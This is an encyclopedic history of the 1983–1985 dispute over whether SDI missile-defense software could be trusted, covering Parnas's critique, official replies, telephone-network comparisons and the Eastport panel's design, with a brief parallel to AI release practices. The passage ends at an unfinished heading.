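# Official replies to the claim that Strategic Defense Initiative software could not be trusted, and similar arguments about AI

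## The software problem of the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1985

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research program on defenses against nuclear ballistic missiles. It grew out of a March 1983 speech in which President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), a Pentagon office, ran the program, which critics and the press called "Star Wars". The debate among computer scientists centered on the software such a defense would need, and on whether anyone could have good reason to trust it before the one battle in which it would be used.

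SDIO officials and advisers answered that sensible design and testing could justify trusting the software. AI developers now face a similar doubt, and some give a similar answer, that they can release systems in steps, learn from each release, and rely on sound engineering. The similarity between these arguments does not by itself show that the older debate influenced the newer one.

### A missile's flight and the work of the software

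A land-based intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a defender's chances of stopping it change a great deal during the flight. *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of the Eastport Study Group, an SDIO advisory panel, gives the timings that planners worked with.

In the boost phase, the engines burn for several minutes. The missile is large, fragile and so hot that a sensor in orbit can find it easily, and a single hit destroys every warhead on board. When the engines stop, a carrier vehicle called the bus releases about ten warheads, each on a slightly different path, and perhaps some decoys. In the midcourse phase, the warheads and decoys coast together through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, the atmosphere slows the light decoys, exposing the heavy warheads, but the defender may have as little as 40 seconds left. Missiles launched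 from submarines can have almost no midcourse phase.

Planners wanted at least one layer of defense for each phase. Weapons against the boost phase had to be in orbit. The Eastport Study Group assumed a weapon range of about 2,000 kilometers, so one satellite could cover about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles were launched from one place, only about 2.5 percent of the orbiting weapons could fire at them in time.

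The battle management software would track the targets, assign weapons to them and coordinate everything else. Official papers group it with command, control and communication as BM/C3. *SDI* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, lists the software's tasks in each phase of a missile's flight. Its examples come from a later design, but the tasks would have been much the same in 1985 because they follow from the missile's flight.

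| Phase | Duration | Main tasks of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | Several minutes | Detect and count launches, identify missile types, find the satellites in range, launch interceptors early enough to catch each bus before it empties |
| Release from the bus | Follows boost | Follow each bus, record what it releases, begin to separate warheads from decoys |
| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | Track every object, pick out the warheads, match the data of different sensors, assign interceptors |
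| Terminal | As little as 40 seconds | Take over the surviving tracks, use radar and the drag of the air to find the warheads, assign ground-based interceptors |

Even aiming required prediction. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, an interceptor flying at 8 kilometers per second takes 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometers, and the warhead moves 1,750 kilometers in that time. The software would therefore need a track file for each object, recording its past motion so that its future position could be computed. When an object left one sensor's view and entered another's, the programs would have to recognize it as the same object. Decoys might number in the hundreds of thousands. Different missiles would be in different phases of flight at the same time, and the enemy might also be attacking the satellites. People could put the system on alert, release the weapons, switch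 to a backup method of calculation or choose among prepared tactics for the last phase, but everything else would happen too fast for them.

### The Fletcher Report

A study team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, examined missile defense for the government in 1983. Volume V of its report, dated October of that year, covered battle management and data processing. The volume's first conclusion, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted, was that specifying, writing, testing and maintaining the software "far exceeds in complexity and difficulty" anything that civil or military programmers had yet done. The size estimate that entered the public debate from the Fletcher Report was 6 to 10 million instructions, compared with about 2 million in the combat software of the Navy's AEGIS ships.

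The Fletcher team described a global database with a track file for every object as its worked example, and its ideal was a system in which every part has all the information. The team offered the example as evidence that the computing was feasible, and cautioned that it was not a design manual. It left open the question of how well programs could assign weapons to targets using only local data, which would make the programs simpler and reduce the data passed around the system. The Eastport Study Group later quoted this question with approval.

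The report's best-known advice was to develop a missile defense's software together with the rest of the system, because the choice of sensors and weapons affects how hard the software is to write. The Pentagon usually acquired weapons first and added command and communications afterward. Fletcher's team called this the "applique" approach and warned against it. The official study and the program's best-known software critic largely agreed on how difficult the task was, but they disagreed about whether a better design could overcome the difficulty.

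### Parnas resigns

SDIO set up its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management to identify the computer science problems that stood in the way of deploying a defense. One member, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his resignation letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas wrote for readers who were not programmers and avoided the politics of missile defense. He had researched software engineering for more than 20 years, including over eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, and had no general objection to defense work.

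In his last essay, Parnas criticized the panel itself. He wrote that none of its members had built real battle management software and that all of them stood to profit if the program continued. That may be a reason to read the panel's later report with care, but it doesn't affect whether his technical argument is right.

### Why a test of software proves so little

The argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Traditional engineers mostly work with systems described by continuous functions, in which, as Parnas put it, small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output. If f(x) is the system's output for input x, and an engineer knows a number L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all inputs in the operating range, then a test at x also bounds the output at every nearby y. A beam that holds 40 tonnes on the test stand will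 hold 39. A modest number of tests therefore covers the whole range, as long as the parts stay within it.

This inference fails for digital systems because they jump between separate states. A program that handles 9,999 objects correctly may stop at the next one because its counter has only four digits. Early digital devices had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware consists largely of many copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test exhaustively. Software has far more states and little repetition. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore that a complete test of a program that adds two eight-digit numbers would take about 1.3 billion years at one trial per second.

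Parnas granted that good structure helps. Programmers can divide a system into small modules and analyze each one thoroughly, but the modules may still interact in surprising ways, because no one can keep all the interactions in mind at once. Mathematical logic might one day help engineers analyze software as calculus helps them analyze bridges, but in 1985 the logical expressions that described a program were often harder to understand than the program itself.

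Taken alone, the continuity argument would count against all software, including payroll systems and compilers, and Parnas did not go that far. The argument shows that a tester cannot infer the rest of a program's behavior from a sample of it. To show that SDI in particular was hopeless, Parnas also needed premises specific to SDI.

### Six properties of the SDI software

Parnas listed six characteristics of the proposed system and drew a consequence from each:

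1. **Unknown targets.** Programmers choose recognition methods, sampling rates and noise filters on assumptions about the objects they expect. Here nobody would know the exact behavior of warheads or decoys before the battle, and the enemy could change some of it on the day.
2. **Unknown equipment.** The computers, sensors and weapons would form a network under attack. No designer could predict which parts, or which links between them, would still be working.
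3. **No realistic test.** Even a minor change to the software of a military aircraft leads to long ground tests and then to flights that come close to battle conditions, and bugs still turn up in combat. SDI would have nothing like the flights.
4. **No repair in service.** The war would be over before anyone could find and correct an error.
5. **Hard deadlines under an unknown load.** Engineers usually meet strict deadlines by working out the heaviest load in advance and building a schedule for it. The load here depended on the enemy, so no one could state the worst case.
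6. **Size and constant change.** Each sensor and weapon would need large software of its own, separate teams would keep modifying it, and the battle management system would have to tie it all together.

Some of these properties are common, since many programs are large or have hard deadlines. The problem is the combination, above all of the third and fourth properties, because the software cannot be rehearsed beforehand or corrected afterward.

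Parnas wrote that SDI met none of the four conditions under which he had seen "fail-soft" software succeed. Such software does not have to be free of errors, because it is designed to keep working, at reduced performance, when parts of it fail. The conditions were that engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, that component failures were rare and statistically independent of one another, that the system had spare capacity, and that any deadlines were soft, so that missing one did no lasting harm.

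He did not defend these denials one by one, and they are not equally strong. The point about independence is the strongest. If three units each fail independently once in a hundred battles, all three fail together once in a million. The chance is much higher if a single cause can disable all three, which engineers call common-mode failure. An enemy attacking the satellites would look for such a cause. A programming error is another, because, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, a copy of a faulty program fails under the same conditions as the original. The lack of a history of failures is also hard to dispute, because nobody had fought such a war. The point about spare capacity is weaker, because a government can buy more of it, and the six properties show only that no one could know how much would be enough. Some deadlines were also less strict than Parnas allowed, because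 after a missed shot in the boost phase the later layers would still have a chance to hit the warheads.

Parnas did not think better tools could save the project. Since 1977 he had directed a Navy effort to rebuild an existing real-time program using the best academic methods. It was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and they worked best for people who had built a similar system before. Mathematical proof of correctness had so far succeeded on programs of well under 500 lines. Both proofs and automatic programming also need a specification, and SDI had no reliable one. He was harshest about the artificial intelligence of the day, in which programmers added a new rule whenever the old ones failed on some case. He trusted these programs less than badly structured ordinary ones, because no one could tell when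 they would fail.

### Working and being trustworthy

Parnas made two claims that he did not always distinguish. He called the software "untrustworthy" in the title of his main essay and concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". Elsewhere he wrote that many computer scientists believe such systems "cannot be built", and that he could not do the job himself even with every resource he wanted. The first claim is about the evidence people would have before a war, and the second is about what would happen in one. A program could be free of fatal errors even if its owners had no good reason to think so.

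His premises support the claim about evidence much better than the claim that SDI software could not be built. The six properties show that nobody could find out before an attack whether the software would work, but they don't show that it would fail. So an official who points to a huge program that runs well has answered the claim that the software could not be built, but still has to say what evidence of its soundness would exist before an attack.

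Both claims are about trustworthiness, not perfection. The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished trustworthiness from correctness, which means that a program meets its specification exactly. Large programs always contain errors, and people rely on them anyway. The agency's working definition of trustworthiness, which drew partly on Parnas, was confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low, for instance below 1 in 1,000. As an example of a catastrophic failure, it gave a fall to a tenth or less of expected performance, such as a system designed to stop 10,000 warheads stopping only 1,000.

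This definition allows testers to avoid the continuity argument, because statistical inference does not require continuity. If they draw trials at random from the conditions the software will really meet, and about 3,000 in a row pass without a catastrophe, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe in any one trial is below 1 in 1,000. At a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, a clean run that long has a probability of 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 percent. Drawing such trials is the hard part. As the Office of Technology Assessment observed, the testers must know the set of possible inputs, which for missile defense means knowing the threat and the enemy's countermeasures. The lack of this knowledge is the first of Parnas's six properties, and it is a greater obstacle to statistical testing than the lack of continuity.

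How much confidence a defense needs also depends on its purpose. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's request for a shield good enough to make the missiles obsolete. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early deployments to provide a near-perfect defense, only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. Software that may not work has some value for that purpose, because the attacker cannot count on it to fail. It has much less value for a government that intends to stop relying on the threat of retaliation.

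### Reliability through use and repair

These arguments rest on the view that software becomes trustworthy only through use and correction. Parnas wrote that programmers do not expect to get a program right the first time. They spend at least as long testing and correcting it as writing it, and managers release it once new errors turn up slowly enough to be acceptable. Users then run into the remaining errors and learn to avoid them until a better version arrives. Programmers also corrected military software in the field. Helicopters carried them out to Navy ships, and in Vietnam debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that housed computers. "It is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable", Parnas concluded. "Software systems become trustworthy after real use, not before", he wrote in a 1987 letter that the Office of Technology Assessment quoted.

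This is a generalization from experience, and Parnas had no proof of it. It would explain why the best software people in the country could build systems that millions relied on but could not vouch for this one. The first real use of a missile defense would be the war itself. Someone who accepts the whole history can still look for a substitute for real use, and SDIO's defenders tried two. One was to simulate battles. The other was to divide the system into parts that people could test and exercise separately, then infer from them how the whole would behave.

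## First replies: research, simulation and the telephone network, 1985

The *New York Times* reported Parnas's resignation on 12 July 1985. Over the rest of that year, SDIO officials, members of the panel and outside scientists answered him in interviews, letters to Congress, electronic mailing lists and public debates. They argued that nobody had proved the task impossible, that research might find better methods, that a defense need not be perfect to deter an attack, and that the telephone network, a larger system, had worked without ever having an end-to-end test. Parnas's best-supported claim was that nobody could know before a war whether the software would work. Only the argument about research included a proposal for finding out, which was to use simulation.

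### A research program

Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management, command, control and communications, gave the first official answer. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reports that he granted it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. He said SDIO had asked Parnas and the other panelists to look for new ones because SDI was a research program. He wanted a "realistic testing program" and was convinced that computer simulation of possible events could provide it.

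So the official and the critic agreed about the methods of 1985. Offutt hoped for better ways of writing programs and for simulation. Better methods would leave fewer errors in the software, but its owners would still need some evidence of how few. Simulation could supply that evidence if the simulated attacks were enough like the real one. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, went further in a letter dated 31 July, writing that engineers could create simulated battles more complex and more stressful than a real attack (McCarthy 1985). A simulator can always add more missiles, but this doesn't help with a decoy that nobody has thought of, because the people who write the simulator have to work from the same guesses about the enemy as the people who write the battle management software. The Eastport panel later drew up a much fuller plan for simulation.

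Major Simon Worden, another SDIO official, said in a magazine article that no human programmer could do the job. He said that SDIO would develop AI systems to write the software, and that the debugging "would have to be AI too". Neumann (1985) published an excerpt from the article in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an electronic digest that he moderated.

The panel did not share this hope. The computer scientist Jim Horning spent 13 August with its members as an invited guest and published a long account in Neumann's digest. He wrote that they accepted Parnas's view that existing techniques could not produce the software described in the Fletcher Report, and agreed that AI, automatic programming and program verification combined would not produce it either. According to him, they were asking whether they could make the problem solvable by changing it, for instance by letting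 the software's needs determine the design of the whole defense.

Horning was surprised by how strongly the members believed that a budget of this size could overcome any technical problem. He told them that a shortage of first-rate people limited software research, and that a large influx of money would at first slow it down by turning researchers into administrators. He also argued that different problems become dominant with every tenfold increase in a program's size. If so, no number of experiments with million-line prototypes could guarantee that a ten-million-line system would work.

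Richard Lipton, a panel member from Princeton, asked how critics could call the panel's proposal impossible when the panel didn't yet know what it would propose. This was a fair complaint about anyone who had ruled out every possible design because of the Fletcher Report. It was weaker against Parnas, whose main objections (an unknown enemy, no realistic test, no time for repairs) did not depend on the design. Lipton also complained that physicists who were offered a few billion dollars would promise to improve laser output by nine orders of magnitude, while computer scientists would not promise even one or two in software production. But physicists can measure a laser's output in the laboratory, and Parnas's point was that SDIO had no comparable way to measure the software's trustworthiness.

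### "No law of computer science"

McCarthy mainly argued that the critics were claiming an authority they did not have. In *Computing for SDI*, a file of rough drafts from late July, McCarthy (1985) wrote that "there is no law of computer science" that prevents even the most complex programs from being verified, or that rules out reliable programs that nobody can test under wartime conditions. The file also has the addresses of Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson.

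Only part of this material reached an audience. In September McCarthy published a short statement in Neumann's digest. He reported that he had written to three Congressmen at the suggestion of Robert Jastrow, a leading scientific defender of SDI, and had told them that no principle of computer science rules out writing and debugging the programs for any particular task. The letter of 31 July is probably the text he sent, but the surviving copy has a blank in place of the addressee's name. He had also made the point at a press conference in August, where it drew one question. Another draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), dated 7 August and written in the name of several people, seems not to have reached an audience.

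The August draft shows that McCarthy was answering Anthony Ralston, another computer scientist. McCarthy quoted a news article in *Science* in which Ralston said that software problems doomed SDI and that there was no prospect in the foreseeable future of writing anything like 10 million correct lines of code. McCarthy's argument is a good answer to Ralston, because no theorem limits how many correct lines people can write.

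McCarthy's argument is a poor answer to Parnas. He posted it on a Stanford bulletin board on 14 August, adding that he was not familiar with the literature on software engineering. Parnas replied the next day that McCarthy was criticizing something he had not read. "I argue a much weaker and safer position", he wrote, "that we cannot know that the program has been debugged." He said nobody could know with confidence whether the program met its specification or whether the specification was the right one. He added that nobody had claimed such a program could not be written. This slightly misstated the record, because Ralston had come close to claiming it, and so had some passages in Parnas's own essays.

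Peter Karp, another contributor to the Stanford board, pointed out that the lack of a law helped neither side. The theory of program verification could not prove programs of this size correct, and it could not show that such proofs were impossible. People had to judge, from everything programmers had learned from large systems, how likely this one was to be reliable enough. An argument from experience with complex systems can be strong without being a proof. McCarthy was in effect asking the critics for the kind of argument that physicists could give. *Speaking as scientists*, a later historical paper on the debate, contrasts physicists, who discussed missile defense in terms of simple systems under physical laws, with computer professionals, who discussed it in terms of complex systems.

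In his published statement, McCarthy also wrote that if the physics allowed a good defense, "the programs can be written and verified", though with great difficulty. He expected computer-checked proofs to play some role, along with extra effort against the most serious kinds of bugs and review of the critical parts by many people. The word "verified" bears on Parnas's claim, but McCarthy gave no reason to think that these measures would be enough. In the same statement, he argued that the Soviets would not attack at the first sign of deployment. One of his reasons was very close to what Parnas had been saying. Even if SDI worked very well, McCarthy wrote, perhaps "no-one will be able to be sure that it is that good".

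### The debate at MIT

In October 1985, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had been campaigning on computers and nuclear war, sponsored a debate at MIT on whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that nobody could. Charles Seitz, who had invented a parallel computer called the Cosmic Cube, and Danny Cohen, who chaired the SDIO panel, took the other side. Bowyer later built a university course on a video of the debate (*"Star Wars" Revisited*, 2002).

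Bowyer's *Video Review* reports that Parnas told the audience "it is absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". By "know" he meant the ordinary confidence a driver has that the car will start when the key turns. Weizenbaum argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specification is unknowable in advance. This is too strong, because programmers can assume a specification and write to that, though the software may fail if the enemy does something else.

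Seitz replied with the panel's emerging position that feasibility depends much more on the system's architecture than on the choice of software engineering techniques. He proposed a hierarchical design. He argued that engineers understand hierarchies well, and that this one would match the physical layout of the defense and divide naturally into modules that were easier to build and test. Cohen suggested that size might even be an asset, citing the space shuttle's software as large, complex and working. Parnas answered that NASA can delay a launch until the last second, but the president cannot call the Soviet Union to delay a nuclear war.

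Bowyer's summary, which he admits is oversimplified, is that Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it". He judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas, and that seems right. Seitz's point about modules was at least partly about testing, but he did not explain how testing the modules would show how the whole system would behave in an attack its designers had not foreseen.

Bowyer also noticed that people who accept Parnas's argument about a Soviet attack tend to think a defense against a handful of missiles might be feasible, which is a difficulty for Parnas because he presented the argument as one of principle. Bowyer's explanation is that a government preparing for a small attack can buy far more capacity than it expects to need, just as bridge builders add a margin of safety. Extra capacity weakens the objection that the load is unknown, but it helps much less with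 unknown decoys, because a defense that mistakes warheads for decoys will let them through however many interceptors it has left.

Cohen returned to the subject on 3 December, when he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that he did not expect any breakthroughs in software, but that people could build software "to do the job" (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). He also suggested that software had become so prominent in the debate because advances in sensors and other technologies had undercut the critics' older objections. Unlike Offutt, who had relied on research to replace the methods of 1985, Cohen expected to manage without a breakthrough. Parnas told the subcommittee that his criticisms applied to decentralized designs as well as centralized ones.

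### Good enough to deter

McCarthy wrote in his July drafts that "perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect". Some people at the panel's August meeting went further, and Horning recorded the opinion that the system would not have to work at all, as long as it was a credible deterrent. Horning had assumed that extreme reliability was one thing that made battle management harder than commercial software, but the panel treated reliability as something it could relax to make the problem easier. Horning thought that it probably would be relaxed, and by accident, because reliability "is less visible before deployment than other system parameters".

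The argument from deterrence is compatible with Parnas's claim but makes it matter less, since an attacker cannot count on doubtful software to fail. Parnas more or less agreed. According to an attendee's account in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), he said at a Stanford debate on 19 December that the Soviets would have to assume SDI worked when making their decisions. He thought the results would be bad for the United States, which would have to act as if it had no defense and keep relying on offensive weapons. Software engineering can't settle whether the results would be bad, because that is a question of strategy.

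John Shore wrote in Neumann's digest in September that even if SDI worked perfectly, nobody could know that it did, so it was absurd to offer to dismantle American missiles in exchange for it. SDIO's spokesmen sometimes went beyond the modest aim of deterrence. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, reported that James Ionson, SDIO's director of science and technology, told a forum at the university on 21 October that there would be an 85 percent chance of stopping all but one Soviet missile. Parnas had said that nobody could have the kind of evidence such a forecast needs.

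### The telephone network as a precedent

The most concrete reply was a comparison with the telephone network. McCarthy wrote in his July drafts that the program AT&T used for electronic switching was "about that long", referring to the 10 million instructions expected for SDI. In the letter of 31 July he gave its length as 50 million lines, with 14,000 interconnections between nodes against an estimated 4,500 for SDI. He wrote that it had worked from the moment AT&T turned it on, although nobody had ever tested it "in 'battle'" (an earlier draft used "end-to-end" instead). Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories who served on a Pentagon SDI panel, made the same comparison at the Senate hearing in December. He said that a large system can compensate for errors, and that the telephone network as a whole is more reliable than its individual components.

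Parnas told the Senate subcommittee that the telephone network differed from SDI in two ways. People had used the network extensively, and it did not have to work against an enemy who was trying to make it fail. These differences matter more than size, since Parnas said at MIT that his argument did not depend on the size of the program. Bowyer later listed six properties that make software harder to design and test, such as real-time deadlines and an adversary with a motive to fool the system. SDI has all six, while telephone switching has the deadlines and, in part, one of the others.

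AT&T did not turn the network on all at once, so the claim that it worked when turned on is also misleading. AT&T brought electronic exchanges into service one after another from the mid-1960s, and each joined a network that was already carrying calls. Henry Spencer, who thought the telephone system more complex than SDI would ever be, noted in the Arms-Discussion Digest that the network had run for many years before software played any significant part in it. Once it did, each day's calls tested the programs under real conditions. Users were also forgiving. Barry Shein of Boston University passed on a friend's stories from Bell about large failures that nobody noticed. A caller who was cut off in Manhattan had no way of knowing that 25,000 other calls were cut off at the same moment, and dialed again.

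Someone at the panel's August meeting proposed giving SDI software something like this daily use by putting it into orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watching how it behaved. Horning recorded both the proposal and the objection that this would not exercise the modes that mattered.

Martin Moore, an analyst at RCA, gave a less famous but in some ways better example. He had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets when they go off course. He wrote in Neumann's digest that nobody could test it fully, because that would mean blowing up a missile just for the test. A failure could kill thousands of people, but Moore considered the risk acceptably low. His example shows that engineers do sometimes trust a system they have never fully tested. Unlike an enemy missile, however, the rocket belongs to the people who run the range and isn't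 designed to deceive them.

### What Kuhn found

McCarthy wanted better evidence than examples, so in an unfinished *Statement on SDI* of December 1985 he proposed a survey of past systems to find what fraction of their failures, delays and extra costs came from software. His impression from newspapers was that the fraction was small. Two years later, in notes for a debate, he complained that neither side seemed inclined to do the study.

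Kuhn (1997) did a similar analysis in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, which doesn't mention SDI. Kuhn worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. Telephone companies had to report every outage that affected more than 30,000 customers, and he classified the reports from April 1992 to March 1994. He measured downtime in customer minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage.

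| Cause | Outages | Average length (minutes) | Share of downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 18 | 1,124 | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 828 | 18% |
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 149 | 14% |
| Errors by other people, mostly cut cables | 73 | 360 | 14% |
| Hardware | 56 | 160 | 7% |
| Software | 44 | 119 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 456 | 1% |

The network was available more than 99.999 percent of the time, and software errors caused 14 percent of the outages but only 2 percent of the downtime. McCarthy's impression was right for this system. Staff mistakes with software, such as installing mismatched versions or entering wrong data, caused another 10 percent of outages and 7 percent of downtime. Even so, Kuhn concluded that software was not the weak link.

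Kuhn's explanation of why the network did so well is less encouraging for SDI. About half of a telephone switch's software only detects and corrects errors, and a missile defense could copy that. Calls can also take another route around a failed switch. But he gave much of the credit to people. Operators watched the switches 24 hours a day and could usually change the software while it was running, and manufacturers could correct a switch from thousands of miles away. They fixed many failures in under an hour, which is fast for a telephone company but too slow for a missile attack that lasts half an hour.

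Overloads, the largest item in the table, are also a problem for the comparison. Kuhn's figures somewhat overstate their harm, since calls already in progress continue. Telephone companies accept overloads because the capacity to prevent them would cost too much, but in a missile defense the enemy chooses the load and has every reason to make it too heavy.

### The outage of January 1990

Kuhn's data begin two years after the network's most spectacular failure, the nationwide breakdown of AT&T's long-distance service in January 1990. Switches need current information about which neighbors are working to route calls around a failed one, so they constantly exchange status messages. Kuhn traced the breakdown to the messages switches exchanged to keep their information about a failed switch consistent.

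The first switch had only a minor fault. It took itself out of service for a few seconds, recovered, and began sending calls again. Its neighbors then updated their records to show that it was back. Because of an error in the program that made this update, a neighbor had to reset itself if another message from the recovering switch arrived at the wrong moment during the update. When the neighbor recovered, it triggered the same error in the switches around it. All the switches ran the same software, so the resets kept spreading through the network, even though no switch had suffered serious damage.

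Buchsbaum's remark that the network is more reliable than its components holds as long as the components fail independently. Moore had calculated the effect of linked failures in September 1985, after Herbert Lin of MIT objected that his earlier calculations assumed independence. Moore imagined 100 defensive platforms and a fault that has already disabled one of them. If the same fault has a 70 percent chance of disabling each of the others, the chance that at least 30 platforms still respond is about 51 percent. If it has a 90 percent chance, the chance that at least 10 respond is about the same. He admitted that he had no idea how common such coupled failures would be, because they come from unknown design flaws or unknown enemy actions.

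Recovery software kept causing trouble after 1990. Of the 44 software outages Kuhn counted, 31 happened while the software was in recovery mode. Several of the ideas Horning heard at the panel's August meeting relied on quick recovery. A small program would restart a platform whenever it detected a problem, and each platform would monitor its neighbors and restart any that seemed to be malfunctioning. Restarting works well for a passing fault, but if the platforms share the software that decides when to restart, an error in it can disable them all at once.

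## The Eastport panel's decentralized architecture

The panel that Horning had visited in August sent its report to SDIO's director in December 1985. Its members gave a fuller answer than anyone had in that year's letters and debates. They proposed giving up much of the coordination in the Fletcher Report's example and accepting some wasted shots in exchange for software that people could write and test.

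### The members and their task

Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute chaired the Eastport Study Group, and its report listed seven other members. Charles Seitz of Caltech, Richard Lipton of Princeton and Alan Smith of Berkeley taught computer science. Richard Lau and David Mizell were scientific officers at the Office of Naval Research. Bijoy Chatterjee worked for ESL in Sunnyvale, and William MacLaren, a retired Air Force major general, was a vice president of V. Gerber Associates in Arlington. Seitz also combined the members' separate chapters into a single report. The members thanked five outsiders, including Parnas, who had left the group, and Horning.

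Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* that SDIO had invited him in May 1985 to join the panel at $1,000 a day. In 1985 he had described the panel's task only as identifying problems, but the panel reported that SDIO had asked it "to devise an appropriate computational/communication response" to the battle management problem and to recommend a research program for carrying it out. Neither description of the task included determining whether the problem had a solution, although the members answered that question too.

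The whole panel met for 17 days during the summer of 1985. Between meetings the members read reports, visited contractors and ran small computer simulations. They worked only with unclassified information. Their chapter on software explained what kind of design to look for and how to organize the search, and they said that it was not a design document.

### A favorable verdict on designs nobody had shown them

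The Eastport Study Group concluded that technology within reach in the next several years could provide the computers and battle management software. It also called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem". SDIO agreed in a covering memorandum of February 1986, which described battle management as potentially the "long pole in the tent", the part of the project that would delay the rest.

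The favorable verdict did not extend to SDIO's existing designs. Earlier in 1985, contractors had completed ten studies for Phase I of SDIO's architecture work. Several of the contractors briefed the panel, and SDIO told the members that it considered these studies representative and among the best. The members found none of them adequate. The contractors had chosen sensors and weapons first and assumed they could add battle management quickly, for less than 5 percent of the total cost. They had also followed the Fletcher Report's worked example more closely than its authors intended. According to the panel, they paid only "lip service" to the structure of the software.

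The members thought most of the proposed designs had enough sensors and weapons in the right places but were not feasible, because the software would have to be too sophisticated and nobody could test it adequately. They made the same judgment about the Fletcher Report's model architecture. The panel therefore largely agreed with Parnas about the designs that existed when he resigned, and the dispute was about designs that nobody had yet drawn up.

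The panel also criticized SDIO for putting system architecture and battle management in separate parts of its organization. The members warned that this could keep the two from developing together, citing Conway's law, the observation that organizations tend to produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. They also noted that many of the Pentagon's biggest software contractors were "literally decades behind the state of the art", so better methods might exist but go unused on the project.

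### What the panel conceded about software

The panel wrote that the battle management software would contain errors simply because of its size. The Office of Technology Assessment later quoted this passage as evidence that critics and supporters of SDI agreed on this. The panel expected no breakthrough that would let programmers write "10 million lines of error-free code", and advised SDIO not to plan around one. McCarthy had hoped that computer-checked proofs would help. The panel would have used proofs for a few critical modules, such as those for releasing weapons and securing communications, but thought it more important to keep those modules simple.

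The problem was therefore to reduce the number of errors and survive the rest. The Eastport Study Group distinguished errors that would disable the system from those that would not. As an example, its members wrote that software errors had delayed space shuttle launches but had never affected the critical code for ascent and descent. They suggested extra checks while the programs were running. A program could reject a value outside plausible bounds, or stop if it was about to add meters to grams. It could also attach a margin of error to its data. A count of 600 launches, give or take 400, would indicate that the sensors disagreed, while 600 give or take 4 could justify activating the defense.

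Such checks catch results that look wrong, but they are much less effective against wrong results that look plausible, and close agreement among sensors means little if they share the same fault. The panel saw a similar problem with another of its suggestions, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system compares the answers. It asked for research into whether different programmers tend to make the same mistakes, because that would weaken the case for the technique.

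In its most important concession, the panel wrote that no analytical method could determine whether people could build the software for a given architecture. Experts could predict this fairly accurately only if they had already built something quite similar. Even a good prototype would leave doubt, because a much larger system could bring new kinds of problems. Horning had told the panel much the same in August. The panel recommended building several prototypes to learn more.

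The Eastport panel declared its "firm conviction" that testable architectures with excellent performance and cost existed. But nobody had built a similar system, so by the panel's own account its favorable verdict was an experienced guess. Parnas's judgment that the software could not be built was open to the same objection, though his narrower claim about the evidence available before a war did not depend on such a prediction.

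### How the hierarchy would work

A writer in the September 1985 issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* described a missile defense that would respond "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond. The panel rejected this idea, noting that an army's commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. Its members saw no reason for a missile defense to be more centralized than an army.

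The panel's preferred design is a tree, with the command authority at the root and the sensors and weapons at the leaves. Battle management is the coordination between the two. The panel compared the sensors and weapons to the peripherals attached to a computer. Each would have enough computing power to aim or process images, but would not help divide the work among platforms. For example, a sensor ordered to search an area for a certain kind of signal would point itself, process the image and send back a short list of measurements instead of the picture.

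Between the root and the leaves are the battle groups, small sets of neighboring satellites able to fight on their own. Because satellites in different orbits drift apart, and some would fail, the membership of each group would keep changing. The Eastport Study Group gave the example of a group a few hundred kilometers above a missile field at the start of an attack. Put in order, the work would go roughly like this:

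1. The group's sensors exchange measurements of the rising missiles. Combining two views of the same missile, which engineers call sensor fusion, gives a more accurate track than one sensor could. The group might repeat this every 10 milliseconds or so.
2. Once the group has permission to fire, its weapon platforms choose targets and shoot.
3. The group sends a condensed picture of the local situation to the level above.
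4. The higher levels combine reports from many groups with data from sensors in high orbits, and give the command authority a summary of the threat. This summary might change about once a second.
5. Orders travel down the tree and become more detailed at each level.

The panel based this division of labor on the rule that the time available for coordination grows with distance, because missiles and warheads move far more slowly than radio signals. A warhead traveling at 7 kilometers per second takes almost five minutes to cover 2,000 kilometers, while a signal takes about 7 milliseconds. A weapon platform can therefore wait a second for data on an object that far away, since the object will have moved only 7 kilometers. The panel's communication requirements followed the same rule, allowing delays of up to a few tens of milliseconds between neighboring satellites and up to a second or two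 between distant ones.

The rule works well for tracking, because information about a distant object is rarely urgent. It works less well for the order to open fire, which comes from the root of the tree, perhaps on the other side of the world, and must reach every group within the few minutes of the boost phase.

### The coordination that remained

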